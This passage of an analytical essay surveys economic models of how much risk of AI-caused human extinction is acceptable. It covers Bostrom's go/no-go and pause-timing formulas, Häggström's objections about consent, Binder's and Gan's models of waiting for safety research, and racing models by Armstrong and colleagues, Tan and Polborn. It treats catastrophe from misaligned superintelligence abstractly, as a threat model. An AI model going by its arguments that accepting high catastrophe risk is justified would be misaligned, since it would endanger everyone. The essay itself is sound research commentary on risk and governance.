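Discounting matters most. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. Endless life would raise the acceptable risk only from 44% to about 45%. Extra years of life therefore have diminishing returns for anyone who discounts them. A prize of 1,400 years is far better than one of 60, but increasing it further hardly changes the acceptable risk.

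The diminishing value of extra life has a smaller effect than one might expect, because Bostrom uses a mild curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from studies in health economics. (It applies to discounted, quality-adjusted years of life, so it is not comparable with Jones's gamma of 2 for consumption.) Someone with this curvature would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Bostrom says that few people would take that bet at a 50% risk of death, and it is hard to believe that many more would take it at 40%.

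The curve also has no ceiling. Bostrom tries a second curve with a ceiling, but he calibrates it so that a successful launch takes people less than a quarter of the way to it. He does not use either curve to test the possibility that a person might have had enough life after a few centuries. Trammell objects to extending utility curves to incomes nobody has had, and the same objection applies to lifespans, though here the extrapolation favours the gamble.

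Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. He admits that this view would justify a considerably later AI launch. He rejects it because old age now comes with illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful AI could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the next year of their lives, but little evidence of how much they would value a nine-hundredth year.

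### Who gains from the gamble

A planner may also give extra weight to people who are worse off, a position known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them cannot wait for a safer version.

People's cutoffs differ little if the prize is 1,400 years. The cutoff would be 99.6% for someone with five years left and 95% for a child with seventy years left. If AI added only twenty years to each life, their cutoffs would be 80% and 22%, respectively. So the weight given to the worse off matters much more for a modest prize than for an enormous one, at least in a choice between now and never.

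The definition of "worse off" also matters. If people who have already lived a long time count as better off, the young get priority, and they would do better to wait. Bostrom thinks past years should not count this way. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that extends life to 50. If there is only one dose, he does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

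All these calculations assume that everyone who survives gets the longer life. Suppose rejuvenation reached only one person in ten. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the formula would still give a cutoff of 77%. The other nine in ten would gain nothing, so their own cutoff would be zero. Fischhoff's stricter benchmark, that a technology should benefit every member of society, would rule out such a launch at any level of risk.

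### What people want and whether they agree

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people want what the go/no-go model maximises. He expects they would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks they would not name 95% or 20%, and probably not even 1%. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, though a believable one.

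Bostrom anticipates some of this. He says that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they misjudge the risks or benefits, or because they give a respectable-sounding answer. But this would justify a launch only if developers could override those stated preferences, which Häggström calls paternalism. He does not object to all paternalism, but he does object to imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone in order to give people radical life extension.

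People also care about others, so a grandmother who would gain from an early launch may still prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so these concerns might roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this reply covers only people alive now, while he also cares about future generations.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. In his 2025 paper, Häggström considers applying the medical rule of informed consent and finds that it does not fit. Hardly any large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without one, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He settles for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central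 issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

When a reader raised a similar objection online, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to inform it. Likewise, analysing the trade-offs of AI is useful whoever ought to decide. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, and requiring consent does not settle how much risk is acceptable, since an informed majority might accept a 30% risk or refuse a 1% risk. But the objection does show that a developer cannot treat a favourable calculation as permission.

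### Whether extinction is worse than many separate deaths

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He concedes at the end of his paper that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner's far stricter cutoffs do not show whether the two should count equally, since they come from the high value placed on each life and not from an extra penalty for extinction.

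Bostrom makes the equivalence explicit in a footnote, where he says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. His formula therefore gives the same verdict on two very different launches. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would surely find the second horrifying. Yet in one respect the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children, rebuild or remember the dead. (Some of the horror at the second may have other sources, such as the deliberate sacrifice of some people for others, so it does not all carry over to the first.)

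The cutoffs are easy to adjust. If extinction is k times as bad as a model assumes, the basic rule becomes

p* = G / (G + k)

where G is the gain from success as a multiple of the value of abstaining. In Bostrom's simplest case G is 34. In Jones's case with gamma 2, 10% growth and halved mortality, it is about 0.41.

| How many times worse extinction is than assumed | Cutoff in Jones's case | Cutoff in Bostrom's case |
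|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 97% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 3.3% |

The main reason to choose a large k is that extinction also prevents all future generations from living. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, which is over a million for each person alive today. If each future person counts as much as a living one and would live 73 years with or without AI, the 97% cutoff falls to about one in 67,000. Häggström no longer relies on such figures, partly because critics dispute the reasoning behind them. He thinks the danger to people alive today is a sufficient argument without them.

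A reader of Bostrom's online version objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This slightly overstates the case, because the formula requires at least a 3% chance of success. But by the formula, a generation offered a 5% chance of 1,400-year lives should have taken it, and two such gambles in a row would have left humanity only a 0.25% chance of surviving. Bostrom had already told another reader that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories share influence. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. On that approach, the 97% limit on acceptable risk reflects only one of the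 theories, and the final limit depends on how much influence the others have.

Neither adjustment for the future is complete without the other. Counting large numbers of future people lowers the acceptable risk if AI changes nothing for later generations, which is the assumption used in the table. It raises the acceptable risk under the assumption behind Jones's 91%, that AI lengthens all their lives and nothing else ever would.

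Protection from other catastrophes can justify some risk from AI however bad extinction is. Suppose AI's only benefit were to remove a 10% chance that something else destroys humanity. The cutoff for risk from AI would then be 10% for any k, because the possible loss is the same with or without AI. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help against new bioweapons and to prevent wars. According to Häggström, Aaronson defended his 2% partly by arguing that so much else threatens humanity and that AI might save it. This version of the argument requires no assumptions about the value of extra centuries, but it requires an estimate of how much danger AI would remove.

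### Developers who argue from the benefits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the benefits of AI central to his public case for building it. According to Häggström, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines AI achieving a century of scientific progress in a decade. In its sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei turns to the dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse and concentrated power, but still insists on pushing ahead with more capable systems. Häggström objects that Amodei dismisses the theoretical case for existential risk too quickly, appealing to his experience of building AI without explaining what that experience showed him.

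Häggström worries that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and feel encouraged to go faster, but he does not show that Amodei or any other developer has adopted Bostrom's cutoffs. A developer can believe in enormous benefits without accepting a 97% risk, or even a 29% one. Aaronson, then at OpenAI, would accept a risk of at most 2%.

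## The case for patience when the gains can wait

Jones's single gamble and Bostrom's go/no-go model both compare launching AI now with never launching it. But a developer who waits can usually launch next year, after more safety research. The basic rule still applies, but V₀, the value of abstaining, now includes the chance to win the same prize later. A larger prize raises both V₀ and V₁, so it doesn't necessarily raise the acceptable risk.

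Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that a year of research would cut this to 18%, and that there is a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe happening first. Launching today is worth 80% of the prize, and launching in a year about 81.9%. Waiting is better whether the prize is a decade of fast growth or a thousand extra years of life.

### What a year of waiting costs

Let r be the risk of launching now, k the fraction by which that risk falls each year, and V the value of a successful launch, with catastrophe again counting as zero. Waiting a year raises the chance of success by k × r, which adds about k × r × V in expected value. Whether a larger V favours launching or waiting depends on what is lost by waiting that year.

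If the opportunity will never come back, waiting means losing the whole prize. In this now-or-never choice, the cutoff for acceptable risk, 1 − V₀/V, rises with V.

If the prize will still be there next year unless something destroys it, waiting costs only a share of it. Let m be the background risk, the yearly chance that another catastrophe strikes first. The delay then loses m × (1 − r) × V. Since V multiplies both the gain and the loss, it cancels out, and waiting pays until the launch risk has fallen to

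r = m / (m + k)

With k at 10% and m at 0.1%, that is about 1%, however large the prize.

Waiting may also have a fixed yearly cost D, such as the running costs of an idle laboratory, that does not depend on the prize. Waiting then pays until k × r × V has fallen to D, so the developer should launch at

r = D / (k × V)

In this case, a prize ten times as large cuts the acceptable risk to a tenth. The table compares the three cases with k at 10%.

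| What waiting costs | Acceptable risk if V is 100 | Acceptable risk if V is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prize (V₀ = 50) | 50% | 95% |
| A share of the prize (m = 0.1%) | 1% | 1% |
| A fixed amount (D = 1) | 10% | 1% |

The middle row shows the model from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Binder assumes that the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence, so the model does not include the size of the prize. Bostrom builds on the same trade-off, but neither he nor Binder compares the three cases.

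In Binder's model, even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting forever, because a constant background risk eventually destroys humanity.

Most real delays lose both a share of the prize and a fixed amount, so the cutoff is m/(m + k) + D/((m + k) × V). As the prize grows, the second term shrinks and the acceptable risk falls towards Binder's 1% rather than zero.

### An astronomically large prize

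Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers a civilisation spread across our local supercluster of galaxies, a far larger prize than faster growth or longer lives. Even on his cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

Bostrom concludes that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's potential value, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it.

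In Binder's formula, a yearly loss of one billionth and a k of 10% give a cutoff of one in 100 million. A planner who started with a 10% launch risk would need about 150 years to get there. But this assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity in the meantime. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the cutoff is back at about 1%, which the planner would reach in 22 years. (This does not contradict the 2003 essay, which recommends minimising total existential risk, not waiting as long as possible.)

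An enormous prize makes the fixed losses from waiting negligible, but it does not by itself justify a very long delay. How long to wait then depends on how fast safety improves and how dangerous the world is without AI.

### How long people alive today should wait

The 2003 essay also notes that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom takes up that problem in his 2026 paper. His formula for the risk at which to launch, when waiting is possible, works out as

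r = (now-or-never cutoff) × B / (B + k)

where B is the yearly death rate plus the rate at which people discount the future. The second factor is Binder's formula, with ordinary deaths and impatience in place of other catastrophes. If people do not discount the future and safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's 97% cutoff falls to 19%. Most of the risk that looked acceptable was acceptable only because the alternative was never.

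The next table shows the effect of a larger prize, assuming a 3% discount rate and the same 10% safety progress. The waiting times in the first three rows come from Bostrom's tables, and the other figures follow from his formula.

| Quality of life after AI | Cutoff, now or never | Cutoff, now or later | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
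| Twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 94% | 32% | 4.1 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 34% | 3.6 years |

A better life after AI raises the acceptable risk here, because the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait counts for less when the prize is larger. But the effect soon levels off. If life after AI is infinitely good rather than ten times as good, the acceptable risk is two percentage points higher and the wait is about six months shorter.

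The speed of safety research matters more, and long waits make sense only when that speed is moderate or the starting risk is extremely high. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50%, no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, it is best to launch at once if safety improves by 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. At 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 90%, it is only 1.7 years, because the safety work is soon done.

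Bostrom doubts that safety will improve at a constant rate. Researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study, so he expects a burst of progress when a system becomes ready to launch, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% for five years after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending just as the rate drops to 5%. The launch risk is still about 26% by then, but it is falling too slowly to justify waiting longer.

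His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In another scenario, the capability is ten years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. A planner who could choose both dates would skip the ten-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice is therefore patient only about the launch. It depends on developers being able to stop at that point and on an unlaunched superintelligence being safe to keep in a laboratory.

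Developers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous a system is. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to his model, the best plan becomes a rule to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar sequence for regulators, who would first decide whether an algorithm needs a restricted trial and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

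### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Patience can be worthwhile even when the feared disaster is much milder than extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a technology that grows faster should sometimes spread more slowly.

Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Some sectors that had already switched then could not switch back, and would suffer damages in proportion to the technology's productivity. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

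A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output gained now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Faster growth raises that loss, because the damages grow with the technology, but it doesn't change the extra output available now, which depends on how productive the technology already is. This resembles the fixed-cost case above, in which the amount given up by waiting a year stays the same while the stakes rise.

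Acemoglu and Lensman value a lasting stream of damages by dividing a year's net damage by the gap between the discount rate, 4%, and the technology's growth rate. The total is 71 times the year's net damage at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. If the new technology is already 20% more productive than a sector's old one, and a disaster would do damage worth three times the sector's output, their condition implies that the sector should switch when the chance of a disaster ever happening is below 3.6% at the slower growth rate, or below 0.6% at the faster one.

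In their simulation the chance starts at 20%, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times output. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 years at 3.8%. (During the early years faster growth can speed up adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.)

The result reverses if damages are smaller than the technology's output. A sector would then eventually want the new technology even after a disaster, and faster growth would be a reason to adopt it sooner. So the paradox applies only to people who think AI could do more harm than good in the sectors that use it. Extinction would certainly do more harm than good, but the model measures damage in lost output and was not built to analyze extinction.

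The model also makes waiting unusually attractive, because in it society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying it in a few sectors first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a related model of how businesses adopt AI, finds that faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive, but that learning from real use can outweigh the value of waiting.

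### Whether the prize will still be there

The case for patience depends on the prize still being available after the delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rival takes all of it. For the developer, this is equivalent to a background risk of 10%. With the original 0.1% added and k still at 10%, Binder's formula gives a cutoff of about 50% instead of 1%. The size of the prize still cancels out, so the higher cutoff comes entirely from the risk of losing it.

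Society loses much less than the developer if a rival wins. If the rival's AI would be just as safe and its benefits just as widely shared, the planner has no reason to hurry. If the rival would launch at a 20% risk, waiting endangers everyone, and by the same reasoning the planner would accept a risk of up to about 10%. The gap between that and the developer's 50% reflects the developer's wish to be the one who wins. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. This suggests that rivalry limits their patience more than a belief that the gains cannot wait does.

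People who die during a delay lose the prize even if humanity eventually gets it. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, a rate he chose to give an average of forty remaining years. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The current rate is lower because most people alive today will die much later, when they are old. Using the actual death rate, with 10% safety progress and no discounting, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from 19% to 6 or 7%. Even allowing for the ageing of today's population, a planner facing a 20% risk would then wait roughly a decade, instead of the eight months in Bostrom's table.

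Those deaths would be a terrible loss, but their weight in the calculation depends on who else stands to gain. If including future generations makes the prize ten times as large, the share lost to those deaths falls to a tenth of what it was, and preventing them justifies a launch risk of less than 1%. The two Bostrom papers reach such different conclusions because people alive today would lose much of the prize by waiting, while humanity over the long run would lose very little of it.

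Medical progress without superintelligence would further reduce what is lost by waiting. In Bostrom's scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the best pause grows to 6.3 years if the death rate has already fallen to the level he expects from a successful launch. It grows to about 15 years if the discount rate is also 1.5% instead of 3%.

The risk of other catastrophes weakens the case for waiting. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence could spread bioweapons or start wars, which would make the period before launch more dangerous than the present. Raising the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% raises Binder's cutoff from 1% to 9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally that halting technological progress is not safe if something risky already exists.

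### Whether waiting makes AI safer

All these results also depend on k, the rate at which waiting reduces the launch risk. The table applies Binder's formula to three rates.

| What could take the prize (chance per year) | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another catastrophe (0.1%) | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| A person's own death (0.8%) | 44% | 7% | 1.6% |
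| A rival or another catastrophe (10.1%) | 91% | 50% | 17% |

Someone who expects safety research to achieve almost nothing should thus accept a far higher risk than someone who expects it to succeed, even if they agree about everything else. That may seem perverse, but if waiting hardly helps, the choice becomes almost now or never again. (Launching can still be worse than never launching, if the risk is above the now-or-never cutoff.)

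Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing this risk, as Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out. Gan models an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Danger comes both from building stronger models and from operating the ones that already exist. A pause stops only the first kind. A month's pause is therefore worth

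(safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of operating the current model

If research teaches nothing, a pause simply gives the current model more time to cause a catastrophe.

Gan takes most of the inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75%. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, would lower that to 15%. If safety gets only its usual share of computing power, pausing for a month does more harm than good after about 16 months of the 18-month period. By then the current model is already very dangerous, and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge. These numbers follow from one group's judgements and are not evidence that a pause would work so well.

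Gan's early pause appears to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. They disagree partly because Gan's model includes the danger an advanced system poses while developers study it before launch, which Bostrom's main model leaves out. They also differ on whether early research remains useful. In Gan's model, tripling the productivity of safety research as AI improves does not justify a later pause. If half of early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to start the pause moves to just after the ninth month, and pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

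How a pause comes about also matters. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving work to less careful developers or into secret military projects. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. He is more favourable to a leading developer pausing to use its own lead for safety work, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up.

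A developer's lead limits how long it can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. If safety improvements cut the risk by 10% a year, a year's delay would reduce a 20% risk only to 18%. If they cut it by about 64% a year, the rate Gan fits to the group's judgements, the same delay would reduce it to 7%.

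## Why firms racing for a large prize accept more risk

A developer whose rivals are weeks behind has to weigh every month of safety work against the chance that one of them launches first. In most economic models of this choice, firms accept risks that a planner would refuse, mainly because of the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's.

### How the cost of catastrophe drops out

Suppose a rival is certain to launch an AI that carries a risk r of catastrophe, which would cost every firm D. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of the race gets W and the loser gets L. A firm that stays out can expect

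(1 − r) × L − r × D

If it races, with an even chance of winning and no effect on the risk, it can expect

(1 − r) × (W + L) / 2 − r × D

Racing is therefore better by (1 − r) × (W − L) / 2. The term r × D cancels because it is the same in both cases. The firm should race whenever winning is worth more than losing, even if the risk is 90% and the catastrophe would kill everyone. An altruistic founder would put a much higher value on D, but D still cancels if the rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway.

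In practice, joining a race probably adds some danger, because both firms now have to hurry. Call this added risk a, and suppose that the loser gets nothing. The firm races if

(1 − r − a) × W / 2 − (r + a) × D > −r × D

so the highest added risk it accepts is

a* = [W × (1 − r) / 2] / (W / 2 + D)

The cost of catastrophe now affects the firm's decision again, but only through the risk that the firm's own entry adds. The table sets r at 10% and also shows what happens if the loser gets a share of what the winner gets. It illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate how much risk any real firm would accept.

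| Winner's prize | Added risk accepted if the loser gets nothing | If the loser gets half as much | If the loser gets 90% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of D | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Equal to D | 30% | 13% | 2% |
| Ten times D | 75% | 26% | 4% |

A large prize makes firms reckless only if the loser misses most of it. A winner-takes-all prize worth a tenth of D justifies 4% added risk, the same as a prize a hundred times larger that leaves the loser with 90% as much as the winner. Firms act on the gap they believe exists between winning and losing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about countries, argues that racers may overestimate what winning would bring.

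A social planner would accept none of this added risk, because the second firm's entry changes who gets the prize but not how large it is.

(A firm without rivals would accept a 91% risk for a prize of ten times D if it had to launch now or never. Usually it could wait instead, and competition takes that option away.)

### Launching at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies the same cancellation to the timing of a launch. Two players watch the value of AI rise, and either can launch at any time. Launching has a cost, and the AI may turn out to be unsafe, in which case both players lose D. Each player launches as soon as leading is worth more than following. The next table applies Tan's formulas to an AI that is 80% likely to be safe and a loser who gets nothing. Amounts are in multiples of the launch cost.

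| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Value at which a racer launches | Value at which launching breaks even | Value at which a planner launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range between the racer's launch point and the break-even point the "suicide region". Within it, players launch even though they expect a loss, because they would expect a larger loss if the rival launched. The planner's figure is higher than both points because it includes the damage to both players.

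A worse catastrophe widens this range by raising the value that would justify launching, but the racer still launches at 1.25. A higher probability of catastrophe does delay the racer, because a winner who dies collects nothing. If the AI were only 40% likely to be safe, the racer would wait until its value reached 2.5. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be (D). But a real disaster would probably also convince developers that catastrophe is more likely, which in this model would delay the launch somewhat.

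D no longer cancels out if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Launching first then seems to that player to protect everyone, and more so as D grows. Suppose a player believes that its AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. With D at 10, it launches once the prize is worth 0.63, instead of 1.25. With D at 20 or more, it would launch for no prize. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds it in the public arguments of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A developer who is right about being safer does reduce the risk by winning, but two rivals cannot both be right that they are the safer one.

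### Whether the rival would really go ahead

The cancellation depends on the rival launching at the same time, and with the same risk, whatever the firm does. This is a strong assumption even in Tan's model, where more research time makes AI safer. If the firm's restraint led its rival to take an extra year, the risk would fall and D would be a reason to wait.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show the difference in a model of two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c when the AI arrives. A country whose rival is already accelerating will bear c anyway, so it accelerates too. But a country whose rival is holding back can still avoid c by holding back as well. It accelerates only if

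(0.5 − x) × prize gap > c

where x is the chance that the slower country wins. If accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75% and the prize gap is 100, the left side is 25. If c is below 25, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 25, mutual restraint is stable, although mutual racing is stable too, because neither country gains by slowing down alone.

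The prospect of a large catastrophe can deter firms that have not yet started racing or that can stop together. Tan accepts this for firms that have not started but assumes that the race is already under way. The two models therefore differ less in their payoffs than in whether a firm can still influence its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, suggests that one firm can sometimes slow the race. As UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, explains, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible, because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly break its promise. This also explains how a company can race while sincerely asking for regulation, since it would prefer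 a slower race but cannot get one by slowing down alone.

### How much safety firms give up

The models so far let firms choose only whether to race or when to launch, but firms can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the later work builds on it. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

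A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The paper's term for e is "enmity", but it works as a prize gap, the difference in value to a team between winning and another team winning. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small safety cut of size ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the prize exists only if the AI is safe. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

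s × e / μ = 1 / n

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n.

In terms of the earlier example, e equals (W − L) / (W + D). If the loser gets nothing, e is 0.5 when the prize equals D and 0.91 when the prize is ten times D. With two teams and μ at 1, that increase in the prize raises the chance of disaster from zero to 45%. Benefits that go equally to winners and losers lower e, which makes the race safer.

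The chance of disaster also depends on what teams know about each other. These chances come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ set to 1, so that dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
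| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners, which makes this knowledge dangerous. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports a later finding that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

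The risk falls in all three columns if skill matters more than haste. If μ is 2 instead of 1, two teams with no information take no risk, even when e is 1. So a large prize gap leads to disaster only if carelessness also gives a real advantage. That advantage may be small when the danger is ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should make AI firms invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. The paper finds that firms mainly neglect long-term research on catastrophic risks, which benefits everyone but delays the firm that pays for it.

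### The least cautious firm

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead assumes that every competitor deploys a technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. A catastrophe follows if any competitor's technology crosses a danger threshold, but nobody knows where that threshold is. If none crosses it, the competitors with looser restrictions are more likely to win.

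The least restricted technology sets the risk for everyone. A firm that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning and protects nobody, so it relaxes its restrictions until they match that rival's. The firm that values winning most, relative to its fear of catastrophe, therefore alone determines the restrictions that all firms adopt. Polborn recalls Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who feared that a bomb might ignite the oceans and at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. The prize is worth nothing to someone with that view, but holding back would not have lowered the danger from a less scrupulous competitor.

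How far the firms relax depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Polborn measures this with a parameter α. If one of two firms has a system that is 10% stronger, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. In his worked example, where the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, two firms end up at

risk / (1 − risk) = α × prize / (4 + 2 × prize)

with the prize measured as a multiple of the cost of catastrophe.

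| Prize relative to catastrophe | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 42% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 56% | 93% |

When the prize is worth only a tenth of the cost of catastrophe, firms accept more risk in a very decisive contest than in a less decisive one. A planner would choose complete safety in all of these cases, because looser restrictions only help one firm take the prize from another and never make it larger.

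These are also the best outcomes the firms can hope for. It is always stable for every firm to be completely reckless too, since a firm that became careful alone would lose the contest without making anyone safer. But in the model, firms can loosen their restrictions at no cost and start out equally strong. If a more dangerous system also cost more to build, less eager firms might not match the most reckless one.

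### Whether more rivals make the race worse

In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, as long as no firm values the prize more than avoiding catastrophe. With a prize of 0.1 and an α of 30, the risk falls from 42% with two firms to 32% with five and 21% with ten. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that more competitors increase the risk.

They disagree because of whose AI can cause the disaster. If only the winner's AI is dangerous, a team with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects its carelessness to matter only one time in ten. If every deployed system is dangerous, a careless firm always endangers itself, and in a crowded field a slight advantage rarely decides who wins. Polborn's assumption fits a world where many companies release similar systems. The other fits a race to a single superintelligence that ends the competition. (The number may stay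 small in any case. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, find that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race.)

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives another reason why more firms make the race riskier. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. The paper also describes a critical market size beyond which firms race at an expected loss. "Market size" here most likely means the number of firms. Dziuda, as quoted by UChicago Harris, explains racing at a loss by the same cancellation as before. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

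Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few players, so they presumably reduce it when there are many. A plausible reason is that a firm with a valuable prize in reach spends the extra resources on surviving to enjoy it, while a firm racing only to avoid losing spends them on getting ahead.

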